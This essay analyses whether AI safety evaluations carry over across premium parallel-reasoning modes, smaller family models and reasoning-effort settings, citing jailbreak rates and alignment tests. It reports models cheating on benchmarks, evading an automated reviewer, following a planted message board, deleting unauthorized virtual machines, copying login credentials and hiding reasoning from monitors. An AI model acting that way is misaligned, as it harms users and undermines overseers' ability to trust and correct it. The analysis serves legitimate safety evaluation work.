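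The argument also has little bearing on safeguards, which parallel attempts could weaken or strengthen. Suppose a jailbreak makes the ordinary model comply 1% of the time. Over 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one complies is about 15%. A selector that looks for the most complete answer might choose the compliant one over 15 refusals, which would make Pro far easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model. If the selector instead returns the majority response, Pro will almost always refuse and will be safer than the ordinary model. The weights are the same in both cases, so only a test of the mode with its selector can show whether Pro is more or less safe.

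An attacker could send the same jailbreak to the ordinary model 16 times, and OpenAI's multi-attempt jailbreak tests allow for this. But OpenAI also monitors accounts for repeated attempts to get dangerous help, and can restrict or ban those accounts. If Pro makes the attempts inside a single request, the account's record may show only one, though the filters that check answers would still apply.

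Agents pose a further problem because discarding an attempt does not undo its actions. If one of several parallel attempts deletes a file or sends an email, rejecting that attempt's answer does not restore the file or unsend the email. A developer can prevent this by letting the attempts act only on separate copies of the user's data. This safeguard is part of the product's harness, so tests of the weights cannot show whether a given product has it.

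### The results for GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI gives at least three results for GPT-5.5 Pro, two of them in biology. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Pro scored 81.67%, compared with 80% for the consensus of human experts. GPT-5.5 scored below 80% when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct. At first glance, the premium mode seems to have crossed a threshold that the ordinary model missed.

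Pro's lead over the experts is very small. OpenAI's Astra card lists the test as having 60 questions. If it was the same size in April, Pro's 81.67% is 49 correct answers and the experts' 80% is 48. The standard error of Pro's score is then √(0.8167 × 0.1833 / 60), or about 5 percentage points, which is three times its lead. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would get 49 or more questions right about 45% of the time.

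Refusals make the comparison even less certain. OpenAI normally reports this test both as measured and adjusted for refusals, but it does not say which score the 81.67% is. If it is the score as measured, Pro did outscore GPT-5.5. If it is the adjusted score, it should be compared with GPT-5.5's adjusted score, which might also be above 80%. The adjustment can change a score by far more than one question. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% as measured and 90.00% after the adjustment, a difference of 16 questions out of 60.

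This did not affect GPT-5.5's safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology. If OpenAI had rated the ordinary model below High because of this test, it would have had to decide whether Pro's one extra correct answer was enough to change the rating.

The other biology result shows a larger effect. OpenAI tested general knowledge of biochemistry, along with the ability to predict protein structures and the products of chemical reactions, to see how much the new model added to what was already available. It decided in advance that a 30% improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking would call for further investigation.

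| Model | Biochemistry score | Gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 1.35 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | 8.29 points |

The new weights added 1.35 points, and the Pro setting added another 6.94, about five times as much. Someone who used GPT-5.5's score to estimate Pro's would have missed most of the gain since GPT-5.4.

Whether Pro came close to the trigger depends on what "30%" means. OpenAI subtracted one score from the other and compared the difference with 30, which implies percentage points. By that measure, Pro needed 60.97% and fell more than 20 points short. But a 30% jump can also mean 30% more than the old score, which would put the trigger at 40.26%. By that measure, Pro gained 26.8% and fell one point short. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by publishing the score that would trigger an investigation as well as the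 size of the jump.

Requiring a 30-point increase is also very lenient for a test on which the previous model scored 31%, because a new model would have to nearly double that score to reach the trigger. OpenAI may have set the trigger so high because, as it notes, the test measures general abilities that correlate with biological risk but don't directly contribute to it.

GPT-5.5 was much further from the Critical level. It could barely distinguish proteins that bind to a target from similar ones that don't, and its DNA sequence designs beat those of a free design program far less often than required. Applying these results to Pro is more reasonable, since Pro would need a far larger gain than it showed in biochemistry to reach that level.

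The shared-weights argument is stronger in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already given the ordinary model many attempts. On the capture-the-flag challenges, it ran the model 16 times per challenge and calculated the chance of success within 12 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored too high for the test to measure further improvement, so OpenAI did not run the test on Pro. On the simulated networks, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Both measures assume that a successful attempt is always selected if there is one, so they may overstate what a Pro mode with the same number of attempts could do.

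OpenAI ran Pro on CVE-Bench, which asks a model to find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.5 and Pro both scored slightly higher than earlier models. The test counts success on the first attempt because an attacker who fails repeatedly is easier to detect. This scoring also makes it a good test of whether Pro provides a benefit. OpenAI used VulnLMP, whose harness already includes parallel work, to rule out the Critical level.

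Even these tests do not establish the most the models can do. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its shorter tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks, and GPT-5.5's performance was still improving at those limits. An attacker with a larger token budget might get better results than either GPT-5.5 or Pro achieved in testing.

### GPT-6 Astra Pro

When OpenAI announced Astra, it also announced Astra Pro for customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Astra Pro is a setting of Astra, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described it as a separate variant. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, describes Astra Pro as the same underlying model with its reasoning mode set to "pro", and OpenAI's developer guide lists pro mode among Astra's features. A typical Astra Pro request costs several times more than one on ordinary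 Astra and takes much longer.

The Astra system card has no results for Astra Pro. It also lacks the statement about proxies that OpenAI included for GPT-5.5, so readers can only assume that the same policy applies.

ChatGPT users could easily pick the wrong proxy for GPT-6 Pro. When a user selects GPT-6 in the model menu, GPT-6 Sol answers at every effort level from Instant to Extra High, according to OpenAI. The next option, Pro, runs on Astra, so Astra is the right proxy for it. Moving from Extra High to Pro therefore changes the weights as well as the amount of computing, and takes the user from a model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity to one that it rated Critical. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan cannot choose Pro in the chat product, but they do get Astra in OpenAI's Work and Codex tools, according to OpenAI.

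Pro cannot raise Astra's cybersecurity rating, because Critical is already the highest level. In OpenAI's expert-led cybersecurity assessments, Astra ran at Ultra effort with up to 64 sub-agents working in parallel and built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. That attack worked on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Pro is unlikely to do more than this within a single chat request.

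Separate tests would be more useful in biology, where Astra is rated High and a higher level remains. Some of the tests for that level ask for numerical predictions, and averaging several noisy predictions usually makes them more accurate. If each attempt has a correlation r with the true values, and any two attempts have a correlation c with each other, the average of n attempts has a correlation of

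r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

On the test about packaging altered virus shells, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Suppose a premium mode averaged 16 attempts. If the attempts were very similar, with c = 0.9, the score would rise to about 0.55, still below the threshold. If they were more varied, with c = 0.7, it would reach 0.62 and cross the threshold. The formula is only approximate here, because OpenAI correlates ranks. Attempts by the same model on the same data are probably very similar, so the lower score is more likely. Astra Pro may also choose one attempt instead of averaging them. Still, a gap of this size does not rule out a different result for Pro, and OpenAI could find out by running the test.

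AI self-improvement is the other field where Pro could matter, since Astra is below High there. OpenAI's method for one of the tests suggests that extra computing helps with this kind of work. For a revised set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI used a special harness with more test-time compute to produce strong reference solutions. It then graded Astra's solutions, made without that harness, by how they ranked among the reference solutions. OpenAI did not use this method to estimate what a premium mode could do.

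### Gemini Deep Think and Grok Heavy

Google has reported more about Deep Think than OpenAI has about most of its Pro modes. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. In August 2025 Google published a separate model card for the Gemini 2.5 version and reported that it had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that threshold, so its results alone would not have revealed the warning. Google had also trained the Deep Think version to make better use of long reasoning, so parallel computing may not account for the whole difference.

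When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it held Deep Think back for a few weeks for further safety tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it included Deep Think in the ordinary model's card, and the mode's results were mixed. In cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of computing, and even a large computing budget did not make it more capable. A premium mode is therefore not always the strongest version of a model, and a developer that tests only that mode could underestimate the family's capabilities.

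Google mostly used Deep Think in the tests of situational awareness and applied the findings to the model as a whole. OpenAI does the reverse. Google's approach is usually safer for dangerous capabilities, since results from the mode with more computing tend to overstate what the ordinary mode can do. It is less suitable for everyday harmful requests, where more reasoning could make a model either more or less careful. The card has no separate Deep Think results for such requests.

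Grok Heavy, xAI's premium mode, has several agents work on a question in parallel and compare their answers. Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode works on the same principle, and its partial results are the closest published evidence about Heavy's safety.

| Premium mode | Dangerous capability | Safeguards | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Partly tested | Carried over | Carried over |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | No result | No result | No result |
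| Deep Think (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Partly tested | No result | Partly tested |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | No result | Partly tested | Partly tested |

xAI tested the multi-agent mode where extra attempts probably matter least and left out the tests where they probably matter most. Its chat results were already so close to perfect for a single agent that more agents could hardly improve them. The single agent's 53% on CyBench left plenty of room for improvement, and because a hidden string proves success in each of those hacking challenges, a team of agents would know when one of them had found the answer.

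Without that proof, such a team might do less well, because xAI found the multi-agent mode worse than a single agent at judging its own accuracy. Agents with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. A selector that relied on agreement or stated confidence could choose a wrong answer and present it with more certainty than a single agent would.

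## Does testing the largest model tell us about the smaller ones?

Tests of a family's largest model give a reasonable upper limit on what the smaller ones could help an attacker do, if the largest stays below the danger level. They don't show how well the smaller models resist jailbreaks or whether those models behave as intended. Across the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families, the worst result on tests of jailbreak resistance and intended behavior came sometimes from the largest model, sometimes from the middle one and sometimes from the smallest.

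The argument for applying the flagship's results to smaller models is that the flagship is at least as capable of anything dangerous as they are. If tests show that the flagship falls below some threshold of dangerous capability, the smaller models must fall below it too.

The largest model's result can stand in for the smaller ones only while the largest model is below the threshold. Once it is above, a smaller model could be on either side. So after Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to compare GPT-6 Sol and Luna with an older flagship instead. Developers will be able to use this argument less often as their flagships cross more thresholds.

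### Dangerous capability

The smaller GPT-6 models score lower on cybersecurity tests, which is consistent with the first premise. On OpenAI's internal exploit test, which uses flaws that are probably too recent to be in the training data, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of cases, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, Astra scored 85.4%, Sol 66.3% and Luna 34.2%.

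The flagship's lead varies widely by task. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs and Astra $15,515, about 8% more. On the exploit test, Astra's score was almost six times Sol's. Fraud probably draws more on business skills than on exploit development, so Sol could be nearly as useful to a fraudster as Astra.

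The first premise also compares the models on equal numbers of attempts, but an attacker may have a fixed budget. Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra, so an attacker could make about five Sol attempts for the price of one Astra attempt of the same length. On the internal exploit test, five independent attempts would raise Sol's chance of success from 5.5% to about 25%, still below Astra's 31.5%. On SEC-Bench Pro, they would raise it from 66.3% to over 99%. Real attempts tend to fail on the same problems, so the true gain would be smaller, but even part of that gain would be enough to put Sol above Astra's 85.4%.

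Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, is the best-known exception to the size order. It had the family's top score, 84.1%, on the July test of tacit laboratory knowledge, while Sol led on the other three tests for High biological capability. Even Terra scored below the older GPT-5.5, which OpenAI thought could be due to noise and to saturation, where models score too high for a test to separate them. Noise and saturation could also explain Terra's lead over Sol. The test has only 60 questions, so the standard error of an 84.1% score is about 4.7 percentage points. Refusals also count as correct, so Terra may have come first partly by refusing more often.

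Some reversals are likely whenever a developer runs several noisy tests. If GPT-6 Sol had an 80% chance of coming first on each of four independent tests, it would come first on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Terra's score is therefore weak evidence against the argument, but a reversal of this size could matter near a threshold. Sol scored 79.2% on this test, where the threshold is 80%, so a sibling with the same true ability could easily score above the threshold.

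GPT-6 Sol's lead over Astra on two of the Critical biology tests is also too small to overturn the ranking by size. Refusals can't explain its lead on the coronavirus test, though, because Astra's score there came from a helpful-only version.

A model's ranking can depend on how much it writes as well as on its ability. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, GPT-6 Luna scored 54.5 and GPT-6 Sol 53.2. Both scored lower than their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and OpenAI noted that their answers had become much shorter and so covered fewer of the details that earn points. Luna's answers averaged 1,255 characters and Sol's 977, so Luna may have scored higher because its answers were longer.

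Cheating can distort a ranking further. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cyberattack tasks and checked every record for signs that the model had looked up the solution or read the answer from the test's own files. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. If a flagship honestly passes 40% of a test and a smaller model passes 45% but cheats on a third of its passes, the smaller model ranks first even though it honestly passes only 30%. ExploitGym guards against this by using a second model to check that each attack used the intended flaw.

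Despite these complications, the argument is sound for dangerous capabilities when the flagship is below the threshold and much more capable than the smaller models. It is weakest when the models' scores are close or when a cheap model can make up for its lower ability with more attempts.

### Resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions

No similar argument works for safeguards, because greater ability can help a model recognize an attack but does not by itself make it refuse. In September, OpenAI tested the GPT-6 family on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. Half came from an attacker that had not contributed to the training data, to check that the models could also resist unfamiliar attacks. The table shows how often each model resisted without the filters that OpenAI adds in the product.

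| Type of jailbreak | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra was the most robust model in every category, so its results are a best case for the family. Anyone who applied them to Luna would have expected severe biology jailbreaks to succeed 1.8% of the time, when the actual rate was 27%.

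Testing only the smallest model wouldn't reliably find the weakest result either. In cybersecurity, Sol did worse than both Astra and Luna. The 95% confidence intervals for Sol (75.4% to 83.5%) and Luna (83.8% to 90.5%) don't overlap, so the difference between those two is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of Luna's higher scores may reflect the general tendency to refuse that OpenAI warns about, since a model that refused everything would score 100% on a jailbreak test. In a separate biology test, Luna wrongly refused 4.2% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% for Sol and 2.2% for Astra, yet Luna still did worst on the biology jailbreaks. If over-refusal explains its cybersecurity result, Luna must be considerably more likely to refuse questions about computer security than about biology. OpenAI could check this by measuring how often each model refuses harmless security questions.

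A refusal stops the attacker whatever the reason for it. The reason matters for later versions, though, because OpenAI might train the next Luna to refuse fewer legitimate requests, which could also remove some of the protection.

In the GPT-5.6 family, the middle model, Terra, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in search results and tool outputs. OpenAI reports that Terra resisted 94.6% of them, compared with 91.0% for Sol and 89.7% for Luna. Together with the jailbreak results for GPT-6, this means the middle model can be either the most or the least resistant to attacks.

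Multiplying the share of jailbreaks that succeed by the model's score on a relevant capability test is a crude way to account for what a jailbroken model can do. The table shows this product for GPT-6, using OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test for biology and its internal exploit test for cybersecurity.

| | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology jailbreaks that succeed | 1.8% | 18.7% | 27.0% |
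| Virology score | At most 100% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| **Biology, combined** | **At most 1.8%** | **9.5%** | **13.3%** |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks that succeed | 8.5% | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| Exploit score | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| **Cybersecurity, combined** | **2.7%** | **1.1%** | **0%** |

These figures are not real probabilities of harm, because they leave out the product's filters and a patient attacker can try more than once. But their order is informative. In cybersecurity, Astra is still the most concerning model, because the smaller ones can do so little once they comply. In biology, Luna answers virology questions almost as well as Sol and complies more easily, so Luna, the cheapest model, has the highest figure. Astra would have the lowest even if it answered every virology question correctly.

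An independent comparison found a much smaller difference between two models from the same family. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, publishes results for 78 models on tests that Gray Swan writes and keeps private. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 2.3%. At the biological rates, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and 97% with Sol, so the choice of model would hardly matter to a persistent attacker.

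Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In November 2026, the hardest of 24 models to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, against which 0.3% of attempts succeeded. The easiest was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

Other independent tests often include only one model from each developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These results are useful for comparing developers, but GPT-5.6 Sol's good result is little evidence that Terra or Luna, which an attacker could use instead, would also withstand the attacks.

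Research on model families with many sizes suggests that training matters more than size alone. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had people attack models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but there was no clear trend with size among models without that training.

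*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) reports a similar result for the open-weight Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Larger models were not consistently more robust before safety training, but they needed fewer examples of attacks to learn to resist them. A flagship may therefore gain more from the same safety training than the smaller models in its family. That would fit the GPT-6 biology results, though it can't explain why Luna beat Sol in cybersecurity.

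*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) found only a limited correlation, across developers, between a model's robustness and its size or capability. The paper analyzed a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AISI, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave as agents, and 62,000 succeeded.

### Alignment

For alignment, the argument's first premise would instead have to be that the largest model misbehaves at least as often as the smaller ones. Two of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 fit this premise. In the honeypot test, which uses very hard ExploitGym problems, Sol tried to use the forbidden shortcut in 59.6% of cases and Luna in 19.7%, both at maximum reasoning effort.

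Part of the difference in outcomes came from skill. Sol reached the answer through the shortcut in 53.0% of all cases, succeeding in about nine in ten of its attempts. Luna did so in 9.9% of cases, succeeding in about half of its attempts. How often a model tried the shortcut is therefore a better measure of its willingness to cheat than how often it succeeded, although Luna may have overlooked some shortcuts it would have taken.

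In the test with the automated reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. Usually the model did this by trying a similar command, although the refusal included an instruction not to.

The order changed in the next generation. None of the GPT-6 models tried to use the honeypot. Only Luna, the smallest, tried to get around the reviewer, and it never succeeded. A developer who tested only the flagship, because it had been the worst case in GPT-5.6, would have missed Luna's attempts.

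The message-board test is an even clearer counterexample. The model must complete a browsing task without internet access and can come across a stored message board where other agents appear to be talking. Some messages urge it to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information or approving illicit access.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the board | At least 96% | At least 96% | At least 96% | 76% |
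| Tried to communicate | 84% | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Took an unauthorized action | 52% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-6 Sol was the only member of its family to take unauthorized actions, so testing only the largest and smallest models would have missed the problem. Astra and Sol tried to communicate about equally often, but only Sol sometimes went on to follow the board's instructions.

Luna's clean result is less certain because the model found the board less often. OpenAI calculated the last two rows only from runs in which the model found the board, so Luna's percentages are based on fewer runs. If there were 100 runs, Luna would have found the board in 76, and zero bad actions in 76 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Luna might also behave differently in a harness that made the board easier to find.

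Larger and smaller models don't improve equally from one generation to the next either. When the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly 16 times as likely as GPT-6 Sol not to tell the user, but GPT-5.6 Luna was only about three times as likely as GPT-6 Luna. The rate of misleading reports in coding work fell by a factor of nearly eight between the two Sol models and just over three between the two Luna models. However, Luna improved much more than Sol at obeying warnings. Estimating GPT-6 Luna's scores by applying Sol's improvement to GPT-5.6 Luna's scores would have given poor results on all three tests.

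Some failures come from lack of skill, and the flagship tends to have the fewest of these. OpenAI found that larger GPT-5.6 models were generally better at completing complex coding tasks without overwriting the user's changes, and tended to make fewer factual errors.

Larger models have not always been more truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested several model families on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they were better at imitating what people write, including the misconceptions. Developers have since trained models to answer accurately, so the old trend is a poor guide to current families.

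Testing the largest model does tell us about the smaller ones for one kind of alignment test, which measures whether a model *could* hide its intentions. This is an ability, and like most abilities it usually rises with size. In one such test, OpenAI tells models to write their reasoning in a particular way, for instance without certain words. A model that can do this may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that for chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 23.2%. GPT-6 Sol was also worse than Astra at evading a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

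That ability can bias comparisons of how often models misbehave. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in a model's reasoning and actions, and treats the rates it finds as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. If larger models are better at keeping signs of cheating out of their reasoning, the monitor will miss more of their cases, and their measured rates will understate their cheating by more.

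Gray Swan uses a single test to measure cheating across developers, running agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's figures allow two comparisons within a family. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which allow two more, but between models from different releases.

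| Models compared | Share of runs with cheating | Same release family? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% and 4.1% | No |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0% and 62.8% | No |

The difference between the two OpenAI models is negligible, equivalent to three runs in 1,000. The difference between the two Gemini 4 models is large and runs against the premise, because the cheaper Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The even larger gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Google also changed its training between generations.

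In OpenAI's honeypot test, by contrast, the larger GPT-5.6 model cheated about three times as often as the smaller one. The largest model's rate of misbehavior is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for the smaller models, and a developer has to test a small model to know how often it cheats.

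## Do safety results change with the reasoning setting?

Safety results change with reasoning effort, but the direction depends on the test. In several studies, models that reasoned longer were harder to trick into giving harmful help. In one comparison of six models on tasks where cheating was possible, all six cheated more at high effort than at low. OpenAI tests refusals at the lowest effort available to its users and dangerous capabilities at the highest, so it publishes little about what its models refuse at high effort.

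### How one model serves several reasoning efforts

A model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. The effort setting changes how much reasoning the model tends to write, and the reasoning then affects the answer. If effort matters only in this way, the chance of answer *a* to prompt *x* at effort *e* is

P(a | x, e) = Σ P(r | x, e) × P(a | x, r),

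where the sum covers every chain of thought *r* that the model might write. If the model would refuse a request whatever it wrote first, a refusal test gives the same result at every effort. If the decision depends on the reasoning, a result at one effort is weak evidence about another.

Testers control the amount of thinking in several ways. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude models a maximum number of thinking tokens and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. They switched off thinking in open-weight models by inserting an empty chain of thought, so they went straight to the answer. Higher budgets produced longer reasoning, but the correlation was modest, so two tests that both report "high" effort may involve quite different amounts of thinking.

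Some products let the user choose the reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, describes a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers decide how much effort Sol puts into a response. Other products use a router, a program that estimates how hard a request is and picks the setting, so the user may not know which setting produced an answer.

For an agent, more effort can also mean more actions. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents at higher effort thought more but took about the same number of turns on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, they also took more turns. Extra turns give an agent more chances to do something wrong. If each action had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the user's permission, the chance of at least one such action would be about 5% over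 50 actions and 18% over 200.

### OpenAI's rule for choosing the setting

In the August card, OpenAI says it runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, to reflect "the vast majority of usage". It runs capability tests at maximum effort to find the limit of what the model can do. The table shows what the safety evaluations leave out.

| GPT-5.6 card, August 2026 | Lowest deployed effort | Maximum effort |
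|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capability** | | |
| Biology and cybersecurity | No result | Tested |
| AI self-improvement | No result | Carried over from July |
| **Safeguards** | | |
| Harmful requests in text and images | Tested | No result |
| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Tested | No result |
| Conversations about mental health and self-harm | Tested | No result |
| **Alignment** | | |
| Overstepping, cheating, metagaming | No result | No result |

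The card reports refusals at the lowest reasoning setting and capabilities at the highest. The missing capability results at lower settings matter little, because a model that reasons less can usually do less. The missing refusal results at higher settings are more serious, because no user gets the refusals measured at the lowest setting together with the capabilities measured at the highest.

The rule makes most sense for everyday harms, such as bad advice to a person in distress, where the total number of bad answers depends mostly on the common settings. A rarely used setting can still matter. If 90% of messages ran at the lowest effort with a violation rate of 0.1%, and the other 10% at high effort with a rate of 0.5%, the high-effort messages would account for 36% of violations.

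The rule is harder to defend for deliberate misuse. An attacker with a subscription can change the reasoning setting, and has good reason to raise it for a difficult task. The most important missing result is therefore refusal at high effort, where the model's help is most useful to an attacker.

The card's figures on refusing dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests don't show whether reasoning effort affects safety. The August version of Sol gave a safe response to 95.4% of the most severe biology requests, compared with 94.3% for the July version. OpenAI doesn't list an effort level with these figures. Even if the two versions ran at different effort levels, the update also changed the model, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of reasoning.

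Testing at a second reasoning setting could help explain a result on self-harm. In long conversations with simulated users, 90.1% of Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, a significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in its online experiments and is investigating the difference. The difference may arise because the simulated users were deliberately difficult, or because some real users chose a higher reasoning setting than the one used in the test. OpenAI could check the second explanation by repeating the simulation at a higher setting.

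Other developers' cards rarely make the comparison easier. xAI reported thinking and non-thinking results separately for Grok 4.1 but not for Grok 4.20. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't specify a default effort level.

### What OpenAI measured across efforts

In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised curves across effort levels instead of single scores, but it provided them mainly for capabilities. For example, it plotted the success rate on ExploitGym against the number of tokens the model wrote, with time limits of two and six hours. It reported only a single score per model for resistance to hidden instructions. It measured metagaming at one effort level, except in its deployment simulation, which used the same mix of effort levels as real traffic.

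The July card does show how reasoning effort affects monitoring. OpenAI had another model read Sol's chain of thought and infer facts about its behavior, such as whether it had destroyed a user's work. The monitor generally did better when the chain of thought was longer, and Sol writes the least reasoning at the lowest effort.

Longer reasoning is also harder for a model to manipulate. When OpenAI told Sol to write its reasoning in a particular way, Sol succeeded in only 1.3% of chains of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Because length strongly affects the results, OpenAI compares models at equal lengths. On one set of moral dilemmas, Sol's reasoning looked much harder to monitor than GPT-5.5's, but Sol had written less. The gap narrowed substantially when OpenAI compared chains of similar length.

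The strongest hint of danger at high effort comes from coding work by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI suspects that Sol oversteps more often than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent at the highest efforts, which staff use widely. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working files. In another, a job could not read its cloud files, so Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine.

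Both cases fit the suspicion, because Sol hit an obstacle and kept going when it should have stopped to ask. But OpenAI didn't publish misbehavior rates by effort level, so readers can't check whether the suspicion is right. System prompts that urged persistence could also make the problem worse, so effort may be only one of several causes. OpenAI could use the deployment simulation to isolate the effect of effort by replaying the same coding tasks at low and maximum effort with everything else unchanged.

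If the suspicion is right, safety tests at the lowest setting would miss this problem almost entirely. People who use Sol for long coding tasks would also face more of the problem than people who chat with it.

### Does more thinking make a model harder to misuse?

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) gave an early, optimistic answer. The OpenAI researchers attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, both now well out of date, at different amounts of thinking, without specially training the models against the attacks. When the rule was clear, such as an instruction to ignore marked text while solving a math problem, the attacks' success rate often fell as thinking increased, in many cases approaching zero.

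The researchers also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of thinking. The participants did not know which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
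| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest thinking level roughly doubled the average number of attempts needed to find an attack, compared with the lowest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, these averages would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. Someone who made 50 attempts would still succeed about 90% of the time at the highest level, compared with 99% at the lowest. For existing prompts, thinking beyond the third level made no clear difference.

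More thinking did not help when the rule was ambiguous. An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until they looked legitimate, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to requests for information with both good and bad uses, which a model may be able to answer without breaking the policy. They also found a prompt that made the models think less, which made them easier to attack. A high reasoning setting therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will think for long.

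Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit of longer reasoning for smaller open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But the effect reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning. A model can write harmful details in its chain of thought and then refuse in its final answer, and a longer chain leaves more room for those details. Results from a product that hides its reasoning may therefore not hold for an open-weight model, whose users can read all of it.

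The benefit of extra thinking may also differ within a family. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that it adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If this holds for GPT-6, Astra would gain more from high effort than Luna, and applying Astra's curve to Luna would overstate Luna's safety.

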